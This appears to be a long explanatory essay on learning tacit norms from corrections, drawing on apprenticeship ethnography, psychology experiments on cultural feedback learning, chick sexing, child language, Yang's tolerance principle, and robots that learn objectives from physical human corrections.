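A learner can get immediate, reliable physical feedback and still be stuck. In "The TEA Set" (1974), Harry Collins studied British laboratories trying to copy the TEA laser, a powerful gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. He found none that had succeeded using published articles alone. Those that succeeded had all been in contact with someone who had already built a working laser. Contact with a go-between who hadn't built one wasn't enough, and some laboratories failed even after contact with someone who had.

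When a laser won't work, the builder learns that something is wrong but not what, much as with Karl's bare "No". The fault could lie in the gas, the electrodes, the wiring or something nobody has thought of. The length of an electrical lead turned out to matter. Early builders didn't all know this, so those who didn't couldn't have mentioned it in an article or on the telephone. But over-imitation can be very useful when nobody knows which details matter. A visitor who copied these builders' layout exactly might get the lead right without either side noticing.

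Collins and Thorne still hold that talk is the main way experts pass on what others need to repeat an experiment, and that it helps to talk near the apparatus. But in a few fields, such as molecular biology, they think researchers agree so completely about procedure by the end of a PhD that the remaining work is solving set puzzles, and they see no reason why machines shouldn't contribute to it without such talk. If they are right, a machine's lack of an apprenticeship should matter most where experts still disagree about how to do the work.

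The laser study comes closer than the craft ethnographies to a test of feedback without contact. The scientists had written instructions and years of training, and they could see every failure of their apparatus, but those without the right contact didn't succeed. However, Collins looked at only a handful of laboratories, and the scientists could stop trying at any time. More importantly, the Canadians who built the first TEA laser had nobody to visit, so they must have learned a great deal from lasers that didn't work. Feedback from the apparatus can evidently be enough for a learner with enough background knowledge and time, at least for getting a device to work.

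### How often do people teach at all?

Researchers disagree about how much teaching goes on in small-scale societies partly because they define teaching differently. In a 2015 review, Michelle Kline divided it into five kinds: tolerating a learner who watches closely, providing chances to practise, drawing attention to an object or place, responding with approval or disapproval to what the learner does, and teaching directly by demonstration and explanation. Corrections are the disapproving form of the fourth kind, which Kline calls evaluative feedback.

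On this definition, the Liberian masters taught whenever they handed an apprentice a pair of trousers that needed only buttons. Lave could therefore report little teaching in the same shop where Kline could count a lot. AFT's *Cognitive Apprenticeship*, an article for schoolteachers, describes a more orderly process in which the expert demonstrates a task, watches the apprentice practise parts of it and gradually hands over responsibility. Tailors in Monrovia might recognise the gradual handover, but midwives in Yucatán would probably find the demonstrations and supervised practice unfamiliar.

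Barry Hewlett and Casey Roulette (2016) found several kinds of teaching, including feedback, in video recordings of infants among the Aka, hunter-gatherers in the Congo Basin. Adam Boyette and Hewlett (2017) followed children aged 4 to 16 among the Aka and their farming neighbours, the Ngandu. In both groups, children learned by observation far more often than through teaching. Since feedback was only one part of the teaching, these children seem to have spent much more time watching than being corrected.

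But counting events doesn't show how much children learned from each. A child may watch someone dig up yams all afternoon and learn little after the first ten minutes, then permanently change technique when an aunt laughs. Under the assumptions used earlier for Ines's office, one correction provided as much evidence as about 24 silences. Even rare corrections could therefore account for a large share of what children know about norms.

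### The missing comparison

People in these workshops combined corrections with watching, helping and handling materials. This doesn't show that corrections alone would have failed. To find out, one would have to study people who tried to learn from corrections alone.

A fair test of what apprentices learn from correction would need two groups. One would watch the master and practise without feedback. The other would never see the master work and would get only verdicts on their own attempts. No workshop would agree to this, but trainees in chick sexing come close to the second group. They learn largely from an expert's verdict on each chick.

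Lave concludes that teaching is neither necessary nor sufficient for learning. The midwives are reasonable evidence that people can learn without much deliberate teaching. They are weaker evidence that people can learn without corrections, because an anthropologist could easily fail to record a grandmother's quick "not so hard", and was absent on many days. The high completion rate among the tailors shows that the arrangement as a whole worked for most of those who began, but not which part of it was responsible.

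What ethnographers notice also depends on what they are looking for. In *Apprenticeship in Critical Ethnographic Practice*, Lave admits that a theory dividing "formal" from "informal" education shaped her questions throughout the project, although she had set out to criticise such ideas. A researcher who expects informal learning to happen without teachers may overlook the teachers who are present. Marchand had an advantage because he worked on the minarets himself, 35 metres above the ground, where corrections are likely to be memorable.

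Ethnography is better than counting rebukes at showing what a correction means in a particular place. A count in Rethemnos would not show that apprentices were supposed to get around some of the rebukes. A researcher had to spend a long time in the workshops to learn this.

### Corrections in the master's interest

Many masters wanted their apprentices to improve but also wanted cheap labour. Lave says apprenticeship in Europe and America has a "deservedly ugly reputation" as a way of controlling and exploiting children and other newcomers. She found the Liberian arrangement benign, and thinks the evidence from West Africa and Yucatán shows that apprentices can learn without being exploited. Where exploitation does occur, she regards it as part of what apprentices learn. In high-steel construction, for example, experienced workers hazed apprentices so roughly that it interfered with learning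 the job.

This makes corrections harder to interpret. When a supermarket manager tells an apprentice to stay at the wrapping machine, the apprentice may conclude that beginners shouldn't touch the knives, but the manager may only be keeping down the cost of meat. When a potter tells an apprentice to sweep the yard again, the potter may be teaching patience or may just want the yard clean. In Ines's office, a bystander's remark could help settle such doubts, but in a workshop the bystanders may be other masters, who have the same interest in cheap labor.

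Former apprentices would be better judges, because they know the trade and no longer have to please the master. But those who became masters now have apprentices of their own and a reason to believe that the scolding did them good. To find out whether the trade's other members thought the scolding was fair, a researcher would also have to trace the people who left.

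## How well do people learn unfamiliar norms from feedback?

Workshops don't teach apprentices only by judging their work, but psychologists can limit undergraduates to that kind of feedback for an hour. In a series of experiments, students tried to learn how people behave in another country from only the words "correct" and "wrong".

### Pizza or Chinese food

Madan, Savani and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Reactivity and Sociocultural Learning*, asked 59 students in Singapore to decide as Americans would in 50 situations from the lives of American college students. In each situation, somebody wanted the student to do something.

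In one situation, the student is at home with a good friend, choosing between an all-you-can-eat Chinese meal and ordering pizza. The student originally preferred pizza, but the friend wants Chinese food because it costs almost the same, is healthier and is unlimited. The student presses Y to go along with the friend or N to refuse. If the student presses N, "WRONG -100" appears in red for two seconds before the next situation, in which a teammate in a gym locker room, hoping to win money, wants the student to play basketball for a ten-dollar bet.

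American students in an earlier study had rated whether giving in would be good or bad for the person under pressure, and their average ratings determined the right answers. Giving in was the right answer in 24 of the 50 situations. No situation came up twice, so the students being tested could improve only by applying what they had learned from earlier situations to new ones.

The students each received 50 immediate and reliable verdicts, probably more than Ines gets in her first year, but their accuracy did not rise significantly between the first trial and the last. On average they got 55.1 per cent right, compared with the 52 per cent a student would have got by refusing every request.

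This is weaker evidence about norms than it looks, because the Americans had rated consequences. Someone can think the Chinese meal would be good for you without thinking it wrong of you to insist on pizza, so many of the answers scored as correct may not reflect standards Americans hold one another to. Average opinions also may not follow a pattern that anyone could learn in 50 trials, and an American student would presumably have got some answers wrong too.

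### Waving and nodding

The later studies used a simpler task. Students imagined they had moved to Kyrgyzstan and had to learn how to greet people there. Each trial showed a new face with a sentence such as "This person is inside during the day and sitting." The student pressed W to wave or N to nod, then saw "Correct" or "Wrong." The researchers had invented the rule, which was to wave outdoors and nod indoors. The time of day and the person's posture made no difference. The feedback was false in a fifth of the 80 trials, to imitate the inconsistency of real people.

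In the third study, about half of the participants learned the same rule in a non-social form. They sorted Greebles, invented objects that psychologists use to study recognition, into types W and N. The Greebles had captions about place, time and posture.

The table shows a typical participant's approximate accuracy at the start and end of each task, calculated from Madan and colleagues' published regression results.

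| Task | Participants | Start | End | Significant overall improvement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American requests (pilot) | 59 | 55% | 55% | no |
| Greetings (Study 1) | 43 | 66% | 68% | no |
| Greetings (Study 2) | 175 | 66% | 74% | yes |
| Greetings (Study 3) | about half of 172 | 59% | 63% | no |
| Greebles (Study 3) | about half of 172 | 54% | 58% | no |
| Greetings (Study 4) | 99 | 62% | 63% | no |

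The men in Study 1 averaged 65.6 per cent. A learner who considered only the six simplest rules (wave outdoors, wave indoors, wave by day and so on) should do much better, even with false feedback. Over 30 trials, the true rule disagrees with a rule based on another cue about 15 times, and the feedback favours the true rule in about 12 of those. Someone who guessed for 30 trials and then followed the true rule would get 81 per cent right overall. But the men had more to consider than the captions, because half of the faces were women's, and in many places people greet men and women differently.

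Participants may also have known some of the answers already. Many people roughly follow the pattern of waving outdoors and nodding indoors, since people outdoors tend to be further away. The greeting group in Study 3 was more accurate than the Greeble group but improved at about the same rate, as one would expect if its members had started with helpful expectations about greetings.

Averages can also hide how individuals learn. Madan and colleagues report that people made no progress for the first 10 or 20 trials, while they tried different rules, and tended to improve once they found the right one. A small average gain may therefore mean that a few students worked out the rule and many never did.

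Even so, students did better with greetings than with the American requests, and one likely reason is that the greetings had fewer cues. Every greeting happened either indoors or outdoors, so the feedback on every trial helped show how location mattered. In the requests, the price of a Chinese meal came up only once, and a student who got that trial wrong couldn't tell whether the price, the friendship or the health benefits had made the difference. When there are more features to consider, more possible norms remain after each correction. But the greeting rule also had no exceptions, and its trials were shorter and more numerous. To isolate the effect of the cues, researchers would have to add irrelevant details to the greeting captions and change nothing else. They would also need a group that received no feedback, which all of these studies lacked.

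Madan and colleagues mainly wanted to know who learns fastest. In the pilot and the first three studies, people who reacted more strongly to stress improved more. In Study 1, for example, men first held a hand in ice water, and those whose levels of the stress hormone cortisol rose most later improved most at greetings. The direct link disappeared in Study 4, where the researchers kept interrupting to ask how stressful the task was, and a separate study of Americans sorting Greebles found the opposite. If the link is real, people who are less bothered by correction may need more of it.

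The skill measured by the greeting task may also help people outside the laboratory. In earlier work, 91 Singaporean students completed the task before a semester abroad, and those who learned faster later reported adjusting better socially.

### Thinking too hard

In *Experiential learning of cultural norms*, Savani and colleagues (2022) ran seven studies comparing two abilities that might help people learn from such feedback, reasoning and recognising patterns without conscious effort. In the first three studies, which used requests like the one about Chinese food, people who were better at recognising patterns improved more, but better reasoners did not. In the next three, which used greetings, pattern recognition mattered most when the researchers made reasoning difficult by adding cues, making the feedback inconsistent or flashing it too briefly for people to notice. In the seventh study,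 pattern recognition mattered less when feedback was delayed. A newcomer who relies on this ability would therefore learn better from immediate feedback, such as a frown, than from comments at an annual review.

Morris, Savani and Fincher found in *Metacognition fosters cultural learning* (2019) that people who tend to monitor their own thinking learned unfamiliar norms faster, apparently because their mistakes surprised them more. Prompts helped only when they came after errors, and those that just gave people a break worked better than instructions to reason about the norm. So Ines should probably pause after Karl's "No", but she needn't work out a theory of the norm.

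The researchers' explanation, in a press release from MIT Sloan (2022), is that no two social interactions are identical, similar ones may be far apart, and people don't always respond well even to the right behaviour. One of the researchers suggests that explicit instruction may therefore do little for people who move abroad, and that they would be better off eating and socialising with locals. That suggestion goes further than the findings, which show who learns best from feedback but not how well the same people would have done if someone had explained the norm.

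### Weighing one thing against another

Suppose the real norm in Ines's office weighs how urgent a question is against how hard Karl is concentrating. A trivial question is fine while he is scrolling idly, a fairly important one is fine unless he is typing fast, and only an emergency justifies interrupting him just before a deadline. The staff couldn't say how urgent a question must be at each level of concentration.

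Psychologists have studied non-social categories with this structure. In the standard experiment, as Rosedahl, Serota and Ashby (2021) describe it, people see one item at a time, press a key to assign it to one of two categories and then find out whether they were right. The items might be lines of different lengths and tilts. If all the long lines are in one category, people can put the rule into words. If membership depends on a trade-off between length and tilt, they usually can't, but with enough trials they still learn to sort the lines.

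Ashby, Maddox and Bohil, in *Observational versus feedback training in rule-based and information-integration category learning*, compared learning from feedback with observation, in which people see the category's name before the item. Feedback worked better for trade-offs, but the type of training made little difference for rules that people could state. In *Delayed feedback effects on rule-based and information-integration category learning*, Maddox, Ashby and Bohil (2003) found that delaying feedback by a few seconds made trade-offs harder to learn, but not rules that people could state. In *Disrupting feedback processing interferes with rule-based but not information-integration category learning*, Maddox, Ashby and colleagues (2004) found that giving people another task immediately after the feedback made these rules harder to learn, but not trade-offs.

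Some researchers conclude that people have two learning systems. One tests rules that can be put into words and needs time to process feedback. The other gradually links what people see to what they do and needs feedback immediately. Others dispute this. Edmunds, Milton and Wills (2015), in *Feedback can be superior to observational training*, found that feedback can also work better than observation for learning rules that people can state. This weakens the case for two systems, though it makes feedback look more useful.

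If norms resemble these categories, the norms that nobody can state may be easier to learn from corrections than from watching. But people in the laboratory typically get hundreds of verdicts on items with only two features. To get similar feedback, Ines would have to interrupt Karl hundreds of times, and he would have to answer immediately each time.

### Fifty-five million chicks

Commercial hatcheries need to separate male from female chicks within hours of hatching. Trainee chick sexers get a lot of feedback, because they learn by sorting live birds that an expert then checks. Professionals interviewed for *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (Biederman and Shiffrar, 1987) estimated that they had taken about 2.4 months to reach 95 per cent accuracy and two to six years to reach their best, sorting around a million birds a year. One hatchery in the 1960s paid a cent for each correct bird and charged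 35 cents for each mistake, so a sexer who was 95 per cent accurate would have owed it 80 cents for every hundred chicks.

Horsey (2002) points out in *The art of chicken sexing* that experts often say they have no idea how they decide. Biederman and Shiffrar took pictures of chicks' genital regions to Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the parts that mattered. They noticed that a tiny bead in that area bulged in males and was flat or pointed in females, and Carlson agreed that this was the difference. None of the professionals remembered seeing a simple diagram of it during their training.

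The researchers then wrote a one-page instruction sheet that took about a minute to read. People with no experience sorted 18 pictures with 60.5 per cent accuracy before reading it and 84 per cent afterwards. A group that took the test twice without instructions did slightly worse the second time. Five professionals scored 72 per cent on the same pictures, which showed mainly rare and difficult chicks. After instruction, the novices tended to get the same pictures wrong as the professionals did.

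The comparison makes the novices look better than they are, because professionals are over 98 per cent accurate with live chicks, partly because they can squeeze the bead to see its shape better. The professionals learned to do that largely by being told whether they were right, so feedback does work. But for most birds, their tacit knowledge was of one visible contrast that nobody had described, and telling people about it saved a great deal of time. An outsider who interviewed Karl and his colleagues might find something similar behind what looks like a feel for office manners.

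Judgments of a chick's sex are also unusually trustworthy, because sexers who disagreed about a bird cut it open to check. If Karl and Amara disagree about whether a question about the client's invoice was urgent, they have no comparable way to check.

### Do parents correct grammar?

Grammar is probably the largest set of tacit norms that nearly everyone learns. Speakers follow it and notice violations, but can't state most of its rules. Gold's theorem is one reason linguists and psychologists have long argued about whether children need corrections to learn grammar.

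In 1970 Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon examined recordings of young American children talking with their parents. They found that the parents approved or disapproved of what the children said based on whether it was true, and mostly ignored the grammar. One mother approved of "Her curl my hair" because she was curling the child's hair. When a child said in a grammatical sentence that a Walt Disney programme was on that Tuesday, a parent corrected the child because it was on another day.

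Later researchers found subtler signals. Some parents, for example, were more likely to repeat a sentence exactly if it was grammatical. But Gary Marcus calculated in 1993 that a child would have to say the same wrong sentence at least 85 times to be reasonably sure from such replies that it was wrong. No kind of signal appeared for all children, at all ages and for all errors. Marcus concluded that the signals were too unreliable to be much use, and that children must have some internal way of getting rid of their mistakes.

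Michelle Chouinard and Eve Clark replied in 2003 with recordings of five children aged two to four, three learning English and two French. They counted how often adults restated what a child had meant in conventional wording. When a boy called Abe said, "I want butter mine," his father offered to put butter on it, and Abe then said, "I need butter on it." Adults reformulated children's errors like this more often than they repeated correct sentences, and the children often took up the new wording or objected if the adult had misunderstood.

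Chouinard and Clark make a good case that corrections exist and that children notice them, but not that children need them. A reformulation is also more like "message me instead" than a bare "No", because it includes the right answer. And Abe heard thousands of correct sentences every week, while Ines may see one or two tactful interruptions. So language learning is good evidence that people can learn tacit norms with few outright corrections, but it provides little evidence about learning from corrections alone.

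### Corrections as messages

According to Chouinard and Clark, a child who hears an adult repeat the child's meaning in different words infers that the adult is correcting them. Mark Ho, Fiery Cushman and colleagues argue that people treat rewards and punishments in general as messages about what somebody wants.

In one set of experiments, people used only rewards and punishments to train a virtual dog to follow a path to its door without treading on the flowers. Many rewarded good steps so generously that a dog interested only in rewards could have earned more by repeatedly leaving the path and coming back than by going home. Such rewards are poor incentives, but they make sense if the trainers meant "yes, that way" and expected the dog to understand. In related work, Arunima Sarin and colleagues found that people expect a harmless punishment with a clear message to be as effective as a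 painful one.

Ines can learn from Karl's "No" by asking herself why a person in his position would say it. If the question about printer paper had been the problem, he would probably have told her to ask somebody else. If he taps his headphones while saying it, she knows most of what she needs. When she reasons this way, one correction can rule out many more candidate norms than if she takes it only to mean that her act was wrong.

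The computer in Singapore couldn't clarify its verdicts with a gesture or adapt them to what the student was likely to misunderstand, so these experiments may underestimate how much people learn from a person who wants them to understand. However, people who look for meaning in feedback may see some that wasn't intended. For example, if Karl snapped because he had a headache, Ines might think he was trying to tell her something.

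### How many exceptions a rule survives

The linguist Charles Yang has proposed one internal way for children to get rid of their mistakes. Most theories of learning agree that a rule needs more regular cases than exceptions, as Shi and Emond note, but they leave the exact balance open. Yang, in *A User's Guide to the Tolerance Principle*, gives a number. A rule that could apply to N items survives as long as its exceptions number no more than

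N / ln N,

where ln is the natural logarithm. That allows 4 exceptions among 10 items, 21 among 100 and 144 among 1,000.

The formula comes from comparing two ways of finding a word form. Without a rule, the speaker searches a list of all N items, starting with the commonest. Yang assumes that the second commonest word occurs half as often as the commonest, the third a third as often, and so on. The search then takes N/H_N steps on average, where H_N is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N. For 100 words this is about 19 steps. With a rule, the speaker first checks a list of e exceptions and applies the rule if the word isn't there, which takes on average

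(e/N)·(e/H_e) + (1 − e/N)·e

steps. With 10 exceptions among 100 words that is about 9 steps, and the rule saves time. With 30 it is about 23 steps, and the speaker would be better off without the rule. The break-even point is a little above 20, and N / ln N is a convenient approximation to it.

Yang uses the principle to explain how children stop saying sentences such as "I delivered you pizzas". Of the 40 most common verbs for giving or telling someone something, 30 occur in the pattern of "I gave you pizzas" and 10 don't, so a young child can treat the pattern as a rule. Of the 50 most common, 16 don't, which is more than the limit of about 13. The child therefore drops the rule and remembers which verbs allow the pattern. Nobody has to correct the child, because verbs that never appear in the pattern count as exceptions.

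In 2026 Yang, Douglas Guilbeault and Spencer Caplan applied the principle to social conventions. Neuroscience News' *Mathematical Rule for How Social Norms Click* describes the coordination games they analysed. In one, two players at a time see an unfamiliar face and each suggest a name for it, winning money if the names match. According to Penn Today, groups settled on a name in about 30 rounds, whatever their size. Players first chose among the names they had met, roughly in proportion to how often each had come up. They committed to one name once exceptions to it were rare enough. A model of this behaviour predicted a player's next choice nearly nine times out of ten, compared with about eight for a model in which players copy their latest partner. A model in which players always pick the most common name did worse than both.

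The model also helps to explain how a minority can overturn a convention. In the experiments, fake players who kept using another name got the group to adopt it when they made up about a quarter of the group. Suppose each player remembers the last 12 encounters, among which the principle allows 4 exceptions. If a quarter of encounters are with fake players, about 16 per cent of the players committed to the old name will remember 5 or more exceptions at any moment. They sometimes use the new name, which gives others more exceptions to remember. If only a tenth of encounters are with fake players, fewer than one committed player in 200 will remember that many exceptions, and the old name survives.

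The result doesn't carry over easily to norms that people learn from corrections. Players lose money when their answers don't match, but nobody thinks it was wrong of them to say "Sarah". Yang's original principle also applies to the number of different words, however often each occurs, while in the game repeated encounters are counted, so the search times that justified the formula for grammar may not justify it in the game.

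The threshold would mislead Ines if she counted every uncorrected interruption as an exception. After ten interruptions, she would infer a norm only if at least six people had objected. People often let violations pass, so perhaps one to four would have objected, and she would conclude that there was no norm. The principle works better for learners who count what others do than for learners who wait for complaints.

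### Is there a special faculty for norms?

Yang's principle is meant to apply to both grammar and conventions, and the Greeble group learned about as fast as the greeting group. Both suggest that people learn norms much as they learn other things. Many researchers on human evolution disagree. In 2006 the philosophers Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich proposed that people are born with mechanisms specifically for norms. One detects signs of a norm in other people's behaviour and infers what the norm requires. Another stores the norm and motivates people to follow it and punish those who don't.

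Norms are important in every society, and people follow them even when nobody will know. By the age of three to five, children distinguish what people do from what they should do. More recent studies found that three-year-olds protest when a puppet does something differently from an adult.

Heyes (2023), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, replies that none of this requires a special inborn mechanism. Societies with similar problems may arrive at similar solutions. Reading is enormously important in many societies, but it is too recent for people to have evolved a mechanism for it. Children's early grasp of norms would be good evidence of such a mechanism only if they knew more than their surroundings could have taught them, but adults constantly reveal their attitudes in casual remarks about other people.

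Heyes also cites evidence against a separate mechanism for learning norms. When people learn that others disagree with their rating of a face or a piece of music, brain areas that process punishment respond. Learning what a group prefers and learning which box earns more points depend on the same dopamine mechanisms. People also confuse what is common with what is right. In one study, children who heard that a group usually listened to one kind of music disapproved of a member who listened to another, and said things like "that's not allowed". A mechanism designed to pick out norms should be better at telling common behavior from required behavior. A newcomer with the same tendency as the children might conclude that an office forbids tea because everyone else drinks coffee.

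One could reply that a norm detector can still be real if it produces many false alarms, and that false alarms may do less harm than missing a norm. Heyes thinks this argument needs evidence about when such mistakes would have helped our ancestors. The Greeble result doesn't settle the question either, because seeing "Wrong" on a screen is not much like facing disapproval. If people do have a special mechanism, both tasks may have failed to trigger it.

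According to Heyes, people inherit general ways of learning that many other animals share, including learning from reward and punishment. She thinks the ability to reason explicitly about norms develops during childhood, through conversation and other interactions with people, and that each generation has to help the next develop it. If Heyes is right, Ines could make sense of Karl's "No" partly because many people had been correcting her and explaining themselves since before she could talk.

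## What have robots learned from being corrected?

Unlike a person, a robot doesn't already know what it is to be corrected, so its designers have to decide in advance how it should interpret a push. Traditionally, they treated a push as a disturbance. The robot's arm gave way for safety, then returned to its planned path when the person let go. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017), Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues argued instead that people usually push a robot because it is doing something wrong, so a push is evidence about what they want.

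### How a push becomes evidence

Suppose a robot delivers the post in Ines's office. For each possible path, it multiplies two features by their weights and adds the results, then takes the path with the lowest total. The first feature is a closeness score, which rises as the path passes nearer to people and has a weight of 0.5. The second is the path's length in metres, which has a weight of 1. The direct path past Karl's desk has features (3, 10), so its total is 0.5 × 3 + 1 × 10 = 11.5. A wider path has features (1, 12) and a total of 12.5, so the robot takes the direct one, and Karl pushes it away.

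The push moves the robot at only one point, so the robot has to guess the whole path that Karl had in mind. Bajcsy and colleagues' method bends the rest of the planned path smoothly in the direction of the push. If the result is the wider path, the robot changes its weights as follows:

new weights = old weights − step size × (features of corrected path − features of original path)

With a step size of 0.1, this gives

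(0.5, 1) − 0.1 × [(1, 12) − (3, 10)] = (0.5, 1) − 0.1 × (−2, 2) = (0.7, 0.8).

Closeness now costs more and length costs less. The update has the same form as the one in coactive learning, but Bajcsy and colleagues derive it from a model of the person. They assume that people tend to push towards paths they consider better, that they dislike effort, and that the robot's initial weights were roughly right. After some approximations, the best new weights w are those that minimise

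w·Δ + ‖w − w₀‖² / (2α),

where Δ is the corrected features minus the original ones, w₀ is the old weights and α is the step size. The first term favours weights that make the corrected path cheap compared with the original, and the second discourages large changes. Setting the derivative to zero gives w = w₀ − αΔ, which is the update above.

One push isn't quite enough. With the new weights, the direct path scores 10.1 and the wider one 10.3. The robot prefers the lower score, so if these were the only two paths, it would disturb Karl again. A second identical push changes the weights to (0.9, 0.6), and the wider path then scores lower, at 8.1 against 8.7. With a step size of 0.2, one push would have been enough, but the robot would also have reacted twice as strongly to an accidental knock.

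Karl wanted more distance and had no opinion about length, but the robot's weight on length fell too. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) improves the method by reducing such unintended learning. One way is to change only the weight of the feature that the push altered most. In this example the push altered both features equally, but if the detour had added only one metre, the robot would have left the weight on length unchanged.

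Bajcsy and colleagues tested their method with ten people and a robot arm that carried a cup. Participants pushed the arm to make it hold the cup upright, keep it near the table or keep it away from a laptop. They used less force and spent less time pushing when the arm learned from them than when it returned to its original path. They also rated the learning arm higher for understanding what they wanted (5.1 against 1.7 on a seven-point scale), though they didn't find it more predictable.

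But the designers had already given the arm most of what it needed to interpret a push. In each task, it considered only its speed and the one feature that needed correcting. The designers also showed participants the path to aim for, so the experiment measured how well people could pass on a standard they had just been given.

### When the robot doesn't know the reason

Now suppose Karl pushed the post robot away only because he was on the phone. Phone calls aren't among the robot's features, so it makes the same update as before and starts keeping its distance from everyone. That afternoon Amara, who is waiting for a parcel, pulls it towards her. This changes the features by (2, −2) and the weights from (0.7, 0.8) back to (0.5, 1). The next morning the robot is as likely to disturb Karl on a call as it was at the start.

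No pair of weights makes the robot avoid people on the phone and approach everyone else, so more corrections only move it from one wrong answer to the other. Ines would also need more corrections to decide whether phone calls or something else explained them, but unlike the robot, she could consider phone calls.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, propose that a robot should estimate how well any of its known features can explain a correction. In their model, the probability that a person gives a particular correction is proportional to

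e^(−β × cost),

where the cost depends on the weights that the robot is considering. If β is zero, the person acts at random. If β is large, the person nearly always chooses the correction with the lowest cost. Other methods fix β in advance, but this one estimates it along with the weights. When a correction looks like a poor choice under all possible weights, β comes out low and the robot learns little from it.

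For example, Karl might hold the robot still at the far end of the room until he finishes his call. This takes some effort but doesn't change the path's length or the closeness score, so the robot should treat the correction as one it can't explain and leave its weights unchanged.

Unfortunately, Karl would also push the robot away from his desk if he simply wanted more distance, so the robot would be confident and wrong. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say it will be especially common when a robot can consider many explanations. They think the robot would discover the problem only after much more human input, when no single explanation fits all of it. Amara's pull helps because the robot can explain her correction or Karl's, but not both.

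### Teaching the missing feature

*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) has a robot ask a person for "feature traces" when the robot's confidence falls below a threshold. To teach a robot arm to avoid a laptop, for example, the person puts the arm above the laptop and moves it away until the distance seems comfortable. The robot assumes that the feature it is missing was strong at the start of the movement and weakened along the way.

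A single trace contains a lot of information because every position on it should score higher than all the later ones. Traces in one test had 39 positions on average, which gives 741 comparisons. The robot trains a small neural network to produce scores between 0 and 1 that fit the comparisons, and adds the network to its features as a new one. It then goes back to the original push, which it can now explain, and updates the weights on its features.

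The method learned most of the six tested features well from about ten traces each. It also recovered the intended objective more accurately than a method that learned from complete demonstrations, even though the demonstrations contained more data. Each trace dealt with one feature, while the demonstrations had to show both what mattered and how much.

Twelve people then taught three features in a simulator, and their results weren't significantly worse than those of experts. One feature was personal distance, which required the arm to keep away from a person, and further away in front of them than at their side. This is close to the norm for conversational distance, which people share but can't state. However, the researchers had chosen the correct distances and explained the feature to the participants, who all had a technical background.

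Bobu and colleagues say they still need to test whether people can teach features they know only implicitly. They also suspect that people may not know how to teach something as abstract as "comfort". Tacit norms are likely to cause both problems. Karl may feel that the robot is intruding without knowing whether the cause is its speed, noise or direction.

A robot that asks for traces is no longer learning from corrections alone, since a trace is a short lesson rather than a response to a mistake. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) presents a later version of the method, in which people can teach each feature separately before the robot makes a mistake, then give demonstrations to show how the features combine.

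In any case, traces can't teach the robot about phone calls. Karl can move the robot's arm away from a laptop, but moving the arm doesn't change whether he is on the phone.

### Moving the laptop instead of the robot

In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) let people correct the scene instead of the robot's movement. The robot repeats the same movement while a person rearranges the objects around it until the movement is acceptable. Since the movement stays the same, only the rearranged objects can explain why it became acceptable.

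The researchers tested this with a laptop that the robot should avoid and a cup beside it that didn't matter. When they gave traces by moving the arm, every model learned to avoid the place where the two objects had been, and none learned that the laptop was the reason. When they moved the laptop instead, one model learned roughly the right rule, two others learned to avoid too wide an area, and the 2020 method did not connect the rule with the laptop at all.

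Another test had the same structure as the headphones norm. The robot had to avoid the laptop when carrying an open cup but not a closed one. The researchers provided traces with the open cup and an equal number of "no preference" traces with the closed cup. Two of the models made almost no errors with the closed cup. As with Gold's learners, examples of what is allowed helped the models learn where a prohibition ends.

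These are promising results from a small study. The researchers made all the traces themselves and haven't yet tested whether other people would think to correct a robot by moving the furniture. They also gave the models a list of object properties, such as being open, fragile or hot. A robot could learn Karl's rule by comparing two otherwise identical scenes, but somebody would first have to add "on the phone" to its list.

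### Better robots get corrected more readily

A robot's behaviour affects the corrections it receives. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, asked 60 people to supervise an arm as it put coloured shapes into matching holes 64 times. Without intervention, the arm would have succeeded in 25 per cent of trials for half the participants and in 75 per cent for the others. Participants could take hold of the arm at any time. They believed it was learning from them and that they would earn more if it succeeded, but it followed a fixed plan.

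People overlooked fewer of the better arm's mistakes, although the researchers had expected them to trust it and overlook more. The last row of the table follows from the first two rows and the arms' success rates.

| | Arm that succeeds 25% of the time | Arm that succeeds 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes that people didn't correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successes that people corrected needlessly | 2.0% | 9.8% |
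| Chance that an uncorrected trial was a mistake | about 26% | about 1% |

People also stepped in earlier with the better arm, unless its movements disguised where it was going. Wang and colleagues suggest that people expect more of a competent robot and give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt. Tiredness seems a less likely explanation. The worse arm did need three times as many corrections, but participants missed more of them in the first half of the session than in the second.

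If colleagues treat people the same way, they may become stricter with Ines as she improves. That would counteract any tendency they may have to correct newcomers more freely because they are still learning. It would also mean that a needless correction is sometimes a sign that she has improved.

People's beliefs about whether a robot is learning also affect how they teach it. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) examines 20 studies of people teaching robots. In some, the robot wasn't learning, but its scripted gazes and movements convinced people that it was, and they exaggerated their demonstrations and adjusted their timing to help it. A human newcomer could probably produce the same effect by nodding at every correction, even without learning from it.

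### What the timing of a correction reveals

Karl might push the robot away just as his phone rings. If the robot could hear the phone, it would learn more about his reason from the timing of the push than from its direction.

Researchers have so far used timing for a simpler purpose, to guess where a person wants a robot arm to go. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, used data from 120 people who had supervised an arm in the same coloured-shapes task and corrected it in 3,585 of 7,435 trials. They trained a model to predict when people would step in, using features such as whether the arm was heading straight for its goal and whether it had changed direction.

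The researchers then worked backwards from the timing of a correction to find which goal would make a correction at that moment most likely. Combining timing with where the person first took hold of the arm and which way they moved it identified the goal better than either source alone. Combining them stopped helping when the researchers included corrections from the last tenth of the movement, when the arm was usually close to the right hole. Timing also added nothing once the person had let go, because people tended to release the arm almost exactly where they wanted it.

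In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) used 876 of the corrections to learn how people judge the arm's behaviour from moment to moment. They compared the person's path after the intervention with the one the arm had planned, and assumed that the person's was better. They also compared moments before the intervention, assuming that each was worse than the previous one until the person could no longer tolerate the arm's behaviour.

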